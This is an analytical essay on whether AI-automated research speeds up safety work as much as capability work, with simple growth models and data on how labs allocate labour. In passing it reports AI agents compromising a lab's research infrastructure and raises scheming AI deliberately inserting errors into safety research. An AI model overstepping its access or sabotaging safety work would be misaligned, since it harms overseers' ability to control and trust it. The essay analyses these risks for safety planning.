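# The symmetry objection: do more capable AI researchers speed up safety work as much as capability work?

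## The claim of asymmetry and the objection to it

AI companies use their AI systems to help build more capable ones. Many people who study AI expect this to make progress faster and faster, and fear that safety work will fall behind. The symmetry objection is that AI systems good enough to speed up capability research can also speed up safety research, so faster progress alone is no reason to expect the gap between them to widen.

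Participants in the debate divide AI research into capability research and safety research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. Safety research makes them safe to build and use. It is mainly alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. An automated researcher is an AI system that does either kind of research (having ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing the results) with little human help. Compounding is the loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI.

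### How far automation has got

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026. According to the primer, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls this delegation AI R&D automation and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, where no human needs to step in. Others use that term more loosely. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, so a mild form of recursive self-improvement is old.

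Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. By "leads" it means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude does large chunks of about 90% of the work under close direction, and that about 30,000 agents were at work in August. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for a full automated researcher. The company's staff still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or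 deploy a system.

AI agents' research ability varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (the running of a trained model). AI models are weaker still at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Given thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the models' best efforts reached 15% of the gain from the human technique.

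It is harder to tell how much all this speeds up the field, and volume of code is a poor guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. The best outside estimate of the effect on progress is much lower. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

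Those two figures yield a rough research multiplier, which is how many times faster a field progresses with AI labour than it would without it. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplied four fifths of the difference, then Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without AI, and the multiplier is about 1.7. The true figure is probably a little higher, since the old pace already included some AI help. The uncertainty is wide. METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Because the multiplier is for capability research,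 one would want the same estimate for safety research to settle whether it is keeping up, and far less of safety research consists of well-defined tasks with scores.

### The argument that safety falls behind

The fear has a simple structure, which is part of its appeal:

1. AI systems do some of the research that makes AI systems more capable.
2. A more capable system does more of that research, or does it better. So each capability gain raises the rate of further capability gains.
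3. Safety gains seem to have no such effect. A better test for deception does not make the next safety researcher any quicker.
4. So capability research accelerates while safety research carries on at something like its old pace, and the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know how to make safe grows with each generation.

The loop in the second step has wide support, at least as a possibility. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works so much faster than people. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that AI could also greatly increase the number of researchers. Only thousands of people now do research at the frontier, but a company can copy an AI researcher and run the copies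 side by side, which could add the equivalent of millions more, and these would then help build better successors. The paper describes the current evidence for a radical acceleration as preliminary.

Lermen's position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (June 2026) presents a fuller version of the case. It makes two claims that are easy to confuse, and the symmetry objection applies to them very differently.

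One claim is that automated AI research amplifies itself. It most directly improves the capability to do AI research, so the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. If research output is roughly proportional to current capability, growth is exponential. Lermen grants that AI already grows exponentially. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight. Together, these trends double effective computing capacity about every 3.7 months. Automated researchers would add something new because they would themselves get smarter and faster, unlike human researchers. Lermen acknowledges that this simple picture assumes automated research overcomes slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The 15% that Owen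 and Bye measured is a reason to doubt that current systems have overcome these limits, but it is weak evidence about systems two years on.

Lermen also claims that automation favours capability research over alignment research, mainly because capability results are easier to score and verify, but also because alignment involves open conceptual questions, such as what it would mean for a system to be aligned.

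The two claims are independent. If AI research compounds as Lermen expects, but alignment results are as easy to score as capability results, the compounding gives no reason to expect safety research in particular to fall behind. If there is no compounding, and AI gives research a single boost that helps mostly where results are easy to score, safety research would still fall behind. The popular form of the fear is forceful because of the claim about compounding, but its conclusion that safety research will fall behind rests on the claim about scoring.

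Lermen names one way that self-amplification itself affects safety. If systems pass from human level to far beyond it in a short time, people have less time to study each generation and apply the lessons to the next. This concern would remain even if safety and capability research sped up by the same factor.

### The reply

In April 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presented the dispute as a dialogue between two invented speakers, Bob and Alice. One side fears that AI will speed up AI research and that safety work will not keep up. The other raises the symmetry objection, which points out that the same AI systems can do safety research and asks why the speed-up should shift the balance.

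The objection is that the conclusion does not follow from the first three steps of the argument. The first two steps are not in dispute, and the third can be granted. How fast a field progresses depends on the tools and labour its researchers have, regardless of which field produced them. Safety research does not need to compound if safety researchers can use the products of capability research, just as a biologist gets faster computers without working on chips.

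If a company has 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and a new model triples what each of them gets done, the company now has the equivalent of 270 and 30. The ratio is still nine to one, and it stays the same when the next model triples both again. The difference between the two groups has grown from 80 to 240 after the first model alone, but the danger seems to depend on how much safety work people have finished by the time AI reaches a given level of capability. In this example, that amount is the same as it would have been with no AI help, although AI reaches that level sooner.

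AI companies reason this way too. OpenAI says one reason to build an automated researcher is that it can also do safety or alignment research, but adds that this does not mean the company should necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes two feedback loops in a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". In the capability loop, people and AI systems push the capability frontier forward, which improves the AI labour available to push it further. In the safety loop, people put sufficiently safe AI systems to work on safety. Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use, but he also includes securing computer networks against rogue AI and improving risk evaluation. Success lets people safely use more capable systems, which then do better safety work. The aim is to keep the capability frontier within the range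 that people can handle safely. People can do this by widening that range quickly enough to outpace the capability loop, or by restraining the loop and holding off on more capable systems when the risk calls for it.

If Carlsmith is right, the third step of the argument is too strong, because safety gains do feed back by determining how much AI labour people can safely use. But the safety loop depends on the improved AI labour that capability research supplies, and Carlsmith notes that heavy restraint on capabilities would stall it as well. The capability loop does not depend on safety in the same way in the short run, since a company in a hurry can keep using systems it has not shown to be safe.

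Carlsmith does not assume that the safety loop will work. He argues that disaster is likely if the alignment problem is hard, there is not a great deal of restraint, and safety efforts cannot benefit comparably from AI labour because alignment research still depends on human labour when capability research no longer does. He and Lermen agree on most of this conditional claim and differ more in the conclusions they draw from it. Lermen sees the likely shortfall as part of what makes automated AI research a new kind of risk, whereas Carlsmith sees the possibility of a shortfall as a reason to try very hard to automate safety research.

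Some people reject the objection because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe for alignment until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith cites a 2024 text in which Leahy and co-authors call the plan to use AI for alignment research an ordering error, since it would require aligned AI to get the help that was supposed to produce it. He attributes a still stronger view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety group: human researchers can't solve the problem unaided either, and people would first have to enhance their own intelligence. If either view is right, a capability gain does almost nothing for safety research, so it can't speed up safety work as much as capability work. Carlsmith answers that nobody should give up on so powerful a source of labour before making a serious attempt to use it.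 That is a fair argument for trying, though it gives no assurance that the attempt will succeed.

### What the objection leaves open

The symmetry objection is only that compounding does not by itself favour capabilities. A gap could still arise from some other cause, and it could be large. Safety research could also keep pace with capabilities and still fall short, because if the present effort is too small for the problem, multiplying both by the same number leaves it too small. There are already signs of a shortfall. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI judges that recent capability progress has outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Someone who fully accepts the objection can agree with that judgement and favour slowing down because of it.

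Given this objection, anyone who expects safety research to lose ground to capability research has to explain what would stop it from making the same use of automated researchers. There are five main candidate explanations.

The most obvious issue is allocation. Automated researchers speed up safety work only if someone assigns them to it, and a company that triples its research labour may put nearly all of the increase into capabilities.

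Research that nobody can check is hard to build on, and the quantity of output makes checking difficult in both fields. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Capability researchers can avoid much of this reading by using benchmark scores, which safety research often lacks.

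Checking also misses some mistakes, and these may do more harm in safety research than in capability research. A flawed training method tends to produce a noticeably worse model, whereas a flawed argument that a model is safe can go unnoticed until people have relied on it. Some errors might be deliberate if the AI system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim its developers did not intend.

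Compute also limits research, because experiments need chips and more capable AI researchers do not increase the supply. The field that depends more on large experiments therefore gains less from extra labour. This could favour safety work if it depends less on such experiments than capability work does.

Some work takes months no matter how many agents are on it, such as watching how people use a system after release or getting institutions to adopt a new practice. AI systems may also become good at safety research only when they are already capable enough to be dangerous.

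## A model in which the common speed-up cancels

Two short equations are enough to derive the symmetry objection. They are only an illustration, because nobody has measured their constants and real research is much more complicated. But they show which assumptions the objection depends on.

### Dividing one field's progress by the other's

Lermen describes the loop with one equation:

dC/dt = kC

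C is the ability of AI systems to do AI research, dC/dt is the speed at which C rises, and k is a constant. C grows exponentially, so it doubles in a fixed length of time. For convenience, C starts at 1 and also serves as the research multiplier, so C = 2 means research goes twice as fast as it did at the start.

In Lermen's equation all research labour goes into capabilities. Suppose instead that a company puts a fraction s of it, the safety share, into safety research and the remaining 1 − s into capability research. If S is the stock of safety knowledge, the two fields progress like this:

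dC/dt = k(1 − s)C

dS/dt = qsC

The constant k is what a unit of labour yields in capability research, and q is what it yields in safety research. C appears on the right of both equations because both fields use the same AI systems. Dividing the second equation by the first gives the safety knowledge that people gain for each unit of capability:

dS/dC = qs / (k(1 − s))

C and time have both dropped out of the ratio, which depends only on how the company splits its labour and how q compares with k. Suppose one company takes four years to get from C = 1 to C = 100, and another takes four months because its researchers in both fields work twelve times as fast. Both reach C = 100 with the same safety knowledge.

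Raising safety's share s from 5% to 20% raises s/(1 − s) from 0.053 to 0.25, so dS/dC rises by a factor of 4.75. It also slows capability growth by about 16%, from a rate of 0.95k to 0.80k. If C doubles every six months at the lower share, it doubles about every seven at the higher one, and takes 47 months instead of 40 to grow from 1 to 100. The lower share is a realistic starting point. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that safety research gets 5% of a lab's compute, and cites Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026.

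The factor of 4.75 is high, because it is calculated as if the last researcher to join the safety team were as useful as the first. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute (some of it comes from studying models already in use) and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Quadrupling the share then makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Under that assumption, the factor in the model above falls to about 1.8. C still cancels, because diminishing returns change how much a bigger share speeds up learning but don't affect the multiplier.

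The cancellation does not depend on exponential growth either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe such loops by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%, with outside inputs such as human labour and compute held fixed. Growth fizzles out if the elasticity is below 1 and keeps accelerating by itself if it is above 1. Lermen's equation is the borderline case, where the elasticity is exactly 1.

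Their rough calculation puts the present loop below that threshold. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and has been increasing lately.

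The difference between 9% and 15% matters a great deal for forecasting AI progress, but it doesn't affect the ratio. If we replace C in both equations with its square root, its square, or a curve that flattens for lack of new ideas, the new term still cancels. So a person can accept or reject the symmetry objection whether or not they expect an intelligence explosion.

A speed-up cancels only if the two fields share it. If a discovery raises k but not q, because only capability researchers can use it, the ratio falls. The ratio also changes if capability grows for reasons other than research labour. Cunningham and colleagues treat training compute as a separate source of capability, and a company can buy more of it without any new ideas. Suppose that extra compute supplies half of capability growth at first, and that AI then doubles the output of researchers in both fields. In that case the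 common speed-up favours safety, because safety progress doubles while capability growth rises by only half. The safety knowledge gained per unit of new capability goes up by a third.

### When safety research gets only part of the speed-up

So far a doubling of C has doubled the output of both fields. Greenblatt's dialogue, which appears in *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, is looser than that: Alice suggests that alignment progress "might speed up by a similar amount". How similar it has to be turns out to matter. Let the safety multiplier be C^γ, where γ is the pass-through exponent:

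dS/dt = qsC^γ

If γ = 1, safety research gets the whole speed-up. If γ = 0, it gets none and stays purely human work. In between, a doubling of C speeds up safety research by 62% when γ = 0.7 and by 41% when γ = 0.5. The exponent may fall below 1 if safety results are harder to check, and may exceed 1 if capability research has to wait longer for computing power. The division now gives:

dS/dC = C^(γ − 1) × qs / (k(1 − s))

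C cancels only when γ = 1. The table covers C rising from 1 to 100 and measures safety knowledge in units of qs/(k(1 − s)), the amount gained per unit of capability when C cancels. The last column gives the safety share needed to produce as much safety knowledge over the whole rise as a 5% share produces with full pass-through (γ = 1).

| γ | Safety multiplier at C = 100 | Safety knowledge gained | Share needed to match |
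|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 251 | 208 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 25 | 34 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 | 22% |
| 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 53% |

With an exponent of 0.5, safety research loses more than four fifths of its gains, because the handicap grows with C. Safety research runs at 2 times its old pace when capability research runs at 4 times, but at only 10 times when capability research runs at 100 times. Compounding doesn't create a gap by itself, but it widens any gap that partial pass-through creates. A company could make up for an exponent of 0.5 by spending 22% on safety throughout. To match full pass-through at every step, it would have to raise the share gradually, to about 34% by the time C reached 100.

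The bottom row represents the popular argument from the previous section, in which safety research continues at its old pace. Safety knowledge then depends only on how much time passes. If the climb takes half as long, people learn half as much, so the problem comes entirely from the speed of the loop.

γ will be hard to estimate from present experience. METR's figures imply a multiplier of roughly 1.7 for capability research at Anthropic. As C rises from 1 to 1.7, safety research gains 0.70 units with full pass-through and 0.53 with none. A difference of a quarter would be easy to miss in a field that has no agreed measure of progress, but by C = 100, safety research would gain about twenty times as much with full pass-through as with none.

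A constant exponent is only one way to describe partial pass-through. *Could we automate AI alignment research* uses another, Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI does a fraction p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the tasks gives a factor of 2, and automating 90% gives a factor of 10. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, had suggested that automated researchers could keep up with a fast takeoff by doing thousands of years of work every week. By the post's calculation, even one thousand years a week would require automating about 99.998% of tasks.

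Amdahl's law fits easily into the model if AI does the automated part of safety research C times as fast. As C rises from 1 to 100, safety research gains 69 units if people still do 1% of the work, 24 if they do 10%, and 8 if they do half. Safety research keeps up fairly well in the early doublings of C, but further gains in C hardly help once the human part takes up most of the time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a fuller model on the assumption in the bottom row of the table. It follows a lab from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. Capability research becomes 28 times as fast over that period. Better models contribute a factor of ten, and more compute contributes the rest. Safety research does not become more productive,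 and each month of it removes 8.3% of all later danger. The first half of the capability gain takes 15.1 months and the second half takes less than three, so the lab learns about a fifth as much about safety per unit of capability in the second half as in the first.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same flat yield, so a year of safety research, whenever it happens, cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Assuming a flat yield amounts to rejecting the symmetry objection at the outset, so results that follow from it are not evidence against the objection. Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing danger, and includes a variant of the model in which the yield triples by the end. Since better models make capability research ten times as fast over the same period, a tripling corresponds to an exponent of about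 0.48.

### The rejoinder that only capability work raises the multiplier

A critic could object that C appears on the right-hand side of both equations and S on the right-hand side of neither. On this view, capability work must pull ahead of safety work because only capability work speeds itself up.

The observation is correct, and the ratio already includes this effect. When capability researchers raise C, both fields benefit equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Safety knowledge even grows exponentially in the model, although no safety result speeds up another. If C doubles every six months, the amount of safety knowledge people add each half-year also doubles.

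The rejoinder would succeed if the gains stayed inside capability research. For example, that research might produce training methods that only capability researchers can use, or AI systems that are good at raising benchmark scores and poor at everything else. But then the gap would come from the low γ, because the same one-way loop with a high γ would produce no gap.

Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities, which makes the two hard for a regulator to tell apart. Suppose that five hours of safety work advance capability as much as one hour of capability work. At a safety share of 20%, capability then grows 5% faster than the simple equation predicts, and safety knowledge per unit of capability falls by about 5%. C still cancels. This correction is small, but a safety team that mostly did capability research labelled as safety work would contribute far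 less to safety than its share suggests.

Under full pass-through, a company gains the same amount of safety knowledge whether it does its safety work at low or high levels of capability. A 20% share between C = 1 and C = 50 adds as much knowledge as a 20% share between C = 51 and C = 100, although the second stretch takes only about a sixth as long. With γ below 1, the same share produces more safety knowledge per unit of capability at low levels than at high levels, and with γ above 1 it produces less.

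### Keeping pace and doing enough

The common speed-up cancels out of the comparison between safety progress and capability progress. Whether safety research does enough also depends on how fast the need for safety knowledge grows as systems become more capable.

Suppose that a company starts with ten times the safety knowledge it needs, that γ = 1, that S rises in proportion to C, and that the need grows as C^1.5. By the time C reaches 100, safety knowledge has grown a hundredfold and the need a thousandfold, so the margin is gone. If the company had raised its safety share from 5% to 20% at the start, it would have run out of margin at a C of about 2,250. With the doubling times used above, that is month 79 instead of month 40. The larger share delays the shortfall by more than three years but doesn't prevent it. In general, a fixed share can keep up forever only if the need grows no faster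 than C^γ.

*Could we automate AI alignment research* similarly distinguishes easy worlds from hard ones by plotting the difficulty of alignment against capability. In the easiest world the line is nearly flat, and very capable systems are no harder to align than present ones. In a hard world the line is steep because problems such as deception become much more likely as capability rises. The post concludes that alignment research can keep up in a hard world only if people limit capability progress.

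In the two-equation model, the shape of the line matters more than its steepness. A large enough fixed share s can match any straight line, because s/(1 − s) grows without limit as s approaches 1, but capability growth then slows almost to a stop. If the line curves upward, every fixed share eventually falls short. Nobody knows which shape is right, and this seems to be a deeper disagreement than the one about symmetry.

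Safety knowledge may also go out of date. A method for detecting deception in one generation of models might fail on the next. Gan allows for this by letting a fraction of existing knowledge lose its value as capability rises. In the two-equation model, suppose that each doubling of C makes half of the stock worthless. When C reaches 100, full pass-through then leaves 50 units instead of 99. Purely human safety research leaves 1 unit instead of 4.6, and its stock stops growing because people only just replace what they lose. Obsolescence therefore reduces the stock by a larger proportion when pass-through is poor.

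Gan's fuller model also shows that safety research can gain as much from better models as capability research does and still fall short. The lab's aim in the model is to hold the monthly chance of losing control of AI below a fixed ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would exceed that ceiling by a factor of about 57, so the lab has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At full speed, with the usual 5% of compute and a flat yield, it manages 2.2 halvings. If the yield triples over the period, the same equations give about 3.1. If it rises tenfold, which matches the gain to capability research, they give about 4.8. The inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75%, and Gan presents the results as consequences of those judgements, not as estimates. With a lower figure for the danger and the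 same ceiling, the lab could meet the requirement.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats safety more as upkeep than as a stock of knowledge, and models alignment as something that decays. Alignment is raised by human safety effort and by the values that AI systems pick up from human-made training data. It is lowered by the gap between the tasks that AI agents can do cheaply and the tasks whose results people can afford to check. For any fixed amount of human oversight, alignment holds until the gap passes a threshold, then decays. The conclusion is close to that of the rising-need example, but it relies on the safety effort being human. If AI could do the safety work too, the threshold would rise with capability. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it can, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

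A requirement can also apply at every generation of AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next one. The hope is that if each step up in capability is small, the current generation can do the extra research needed. A common speed-up does not harm this plan if companies keep the steps the same size and take them more often. But a company that trains a new generation every six months, whatever the pace of research, takes larger steps as research speeds up. Each generation is twice as capable as the last if C doubles every six months, but eight times as capable if C doubles every two months. Compounding could then make the plan fail even with γ = 1.

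If the need grows faster than the supply, the company has to keep raising s. At s = 1, it has paused capability research and all its labour goes to safety. A month of this at C = 100 adds a hundred times as much safety knowledge as a month at C = 1 with full pass-through, or ten times as much with an exponent of 0.5. Carlsmith similarly argues in *AI for AI safety* that if people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, it achieves more once AI systems are good enough to transform safety work. Carlsmith adds that a promise to race ahead and brake at the last moment deserves suspicion.

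### What has to hold for the speed-up to cancel

The result assumes that both fields have equal access to AI labour. If capability researchers use each new model at once and safety researchers get it six months later, and C doubles every six months, safety research always works with half the multiplier, so the ratio is half what it would be with equal access. If C doubles every three months, the same lag makes it a quarter, so the speed of the loop matters again. A lag for capability researchers would help safety. Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to make capability research use older models, nine months old in the group's example.

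The cancellation also requires that the usefulness of AI labour in safety research, relative to capability research, stay constant as AI improves. An hour of AI labour can achieve less in safety research. If that disadvantage is constant, it only makes q smaller, and a single increase in the safety share can compensate for it. If the disadvantage grows with capability, γ is below 1, and the safety share must keep rising to compensate.

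Finally, there must be no delays. With γ = 1 and C doubling every six months, half of the safety knowledge gained in a 40-month climb arrives in the last six months, and it helps only if people can use it that quickly. Work outside both fields may not speed up at all. *Could we automate AI alignment research* describes a hypothetical case in which solving alignment and building human-level AI would each take ten years, and automation cuts each to one year. Both speed up equally, but the post says the world would probably be worse off, because governance and regulation would have one year instead of ten.

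The equations also have s as a fixed number. In a real company, s depends on decisions about budgets, staff and computing time, and those decisions can change as AI labour becomes cheaper and more plentiful.

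## How much automated labour goes to safety

Many plans for making very capable AI safe depend on AI systems doing the research needed to align their successors. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, calls this "alignment bootstrapping" and finds it in the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in several that safety researchers have written independently. These plans assume that companies will give a good deal of AI labour to safety once they have it, which Dickens doubts.

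Dickens expects AI companies to divide their AI researchers much as they divide their human ones, with nearly all of them on capabilities. These companies already employ many researchers of human-level intelligence, and they put only a small percentage of them on alignment. He asks why, if it would make sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, companies don't already put most of their human researchers on it.

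### Whether a constant 5% is enough

Greenblatt replied that the plan might work even if Dickens is right about how labour will be divided. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment today and still spends 5% when it has human-level AI, that 5% would get more done as AI improves. The alignment workforce would therefore become more capable as alignment gets harder and more important.

This is the symmetry objection applied to a company that never changes its priorities. Greenblatt adds that whether 5% is enough depends on how hard alignment is compared with advancing capabilities. He guesses that the chance of success keeps rising with the resources a company puts in. Dickens answers that 5% is probably too little.

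They disagree less about what companies will do than about how much alignment research is needed. If companies treat AI researchers like human ones, as Dickens predicts, the safety share s will stay constant, as it must for the common speed-up to cancel. Allocation would widen the gap with each generation only if s fell. If s fell from 5% to 2% as AI labour became plentiful, the safety knowledge gained per unit of capability would drop by about 60%. Dickens's separate complaint that 5% is too little would apply even if AI did no research.

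Greenblatt is not content with 5% either. He thinks pausing capability work for even a few years once AI is roughly at human level would massively improve the situation, but that companies are unlikely to do it.

Companies could defend giving safety a low share of their automated labour today by saying that present systems are far from dangerous and that they will move labour to safety when danger is near. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies behaved less recklessly now. He argues that a company that means to put safety first when the choice is hard should prove it by doing so now, while the choice is easier. Outsiders today can't distinguish a company that plans to switch later from one that never will.

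### Competition, revenue and the market for safety

Dickens expects competition to prevent companies from switching their AI to alignment work. When the first company builds human-level AI, the second will be at most a few months behind, and the leader will say it cannot spare its AI for alignment because it has to stay ahead. It can give the same reason at every later stage.

The two-equation model gives a rough estimate of how quickly a company would lose its lead by resisting this pressure. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its only rival, both put 5% of their labour into safety, and neither learns from the other. If the leader raises its share to 20% and the rival doesn't, the rival catches up after 19 months. If the leader raises it to 50%, the rival catches up after only about six months. These times are the same however fast AI is improving. A company with a small lead can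 therefore make a modest increase and stay ahead for some time, but it would lose the lead fairly soon if it made the kind of shift that the bootstrapping plans seem to call for.

If both companies raised their shares together, neither would lose ground, so each has a reason to make its restraint depend on the other's. Something similar has happened to promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems come close to danger thresholds, and that some of them make the pledge conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers include prominent people with the same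 concerns. That is a reason to discount the reviewers' grades, but less of a reason to doubt that the companies retreated, since anyone can compare their old and new policies.

Revenue mostly pushes the same way. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty that most companies don't have. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty gives directors some protection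 if they spend on safety at the stockholders' expense, but it doesn't specify an amount.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that the field can choose which capabilities to pursue. As Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases him in *An Alien Mind*, developers have so far steered mostly towards recursive self-improvement, along with automated alignment researchers. Pachocki also says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when it needs to, but cannot manage the problem alone.

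Safety can also bring in money. In a profile of Anthropic, Fortune calls it "the AI company for business" and heads one section "Safety leads to sales". Businesses want AI that follows instructions, keeps their data private and doesn't wreck their systems, so research that makes models more trustworthy can pay for itself. However, customers can only reward safety they can observe. They will notice if an agent deletes their files, but they can't tell whether its maker would know how to align a system two generations more capable.

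Unsafe agents also disrupt capability research. OpenAI reports that on 20 July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. According to the company, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work under tighter restrictions. Such disruption gives a company a commercial reason to spend on safety even without pressure from customers or regulators. Like pressure from customers, though, it is an incentive to make current systems safe enough to use, and a much weaker incentive to do research that would help only with later systems.

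### What is known about the shares

Public figures on the safety share measure several different things, and most of them are not s.

Staff numbers depend on who counts as a safety researcher. The clearest public judgement comes from the Future of Life Institute, which found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The institute relied on public material because xAI did not answer its survey.

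Publications are easier to count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, running up to 2025, and used a language model to sort them by title into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the count missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work, so its decline may be partly an artefact. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with frontier language models. The most serious objection is that companies publish safety research fairly freely but rarely publish research that would help rivals improve their best models. A count of publications therefore probably overstates the safety share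 of frontier work, and a rise in that count's safety share could mean only that a company has become more secretive about capabilities.

For computing power, the closest thing to a measurement of s is an Anthropic figure, cited by Gan, that safety work used 6% of research compute in a single week. Safety's share of labour would be somewhat higher if capability research needs more computing power per researcher, as Greenblatt suggests.

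Two larger figures from OpenAI relate to safety but don't measure the share of automated labour that goes to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new monitoring system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. The extra computing is used to watch AI systems as they work, including those that do capability research, so a company could run the system everywhere and do no safety research. The second figure is for experiments on models in the class of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Between 20 July and 6 August 2026, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on these models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI was responding to an emergency at the time, and the figure covers only one class of model and one kind of training. It does show that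 a company can move its resources quickly when it thinks it has to.

Financial accounts are less helpful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. None of these categories separates safety from capabilities, and for Anthropic the group cannot separate out staff. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has committed $25 billion to two areas, curing disease and "AI resilience", which includes safety research, independent testing and industry standards. In March 2026 it said it would invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Even if much of this money reaches safety researchers, it will add to the field's work without changing how OpenAI divides its own labour.

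That leaves agent time, which matters more each month. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI sorts the agents' output by phase of research (deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) but not by purpose. Fixing a bug in an experiment counts as building whether the experiment tests a lie detector or a cheaper training method.

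Staff numbers become a less reliable guide to s as the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays rises. Suppose that 10% of a company's researchers work on safety but only 3% of its agent time does, and that a day of either kind of labour counts the same. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, the overall safety share would be 4.7%. At a ratio of 30, it would be 3.2%, even with 10% of researchers still working on safety.

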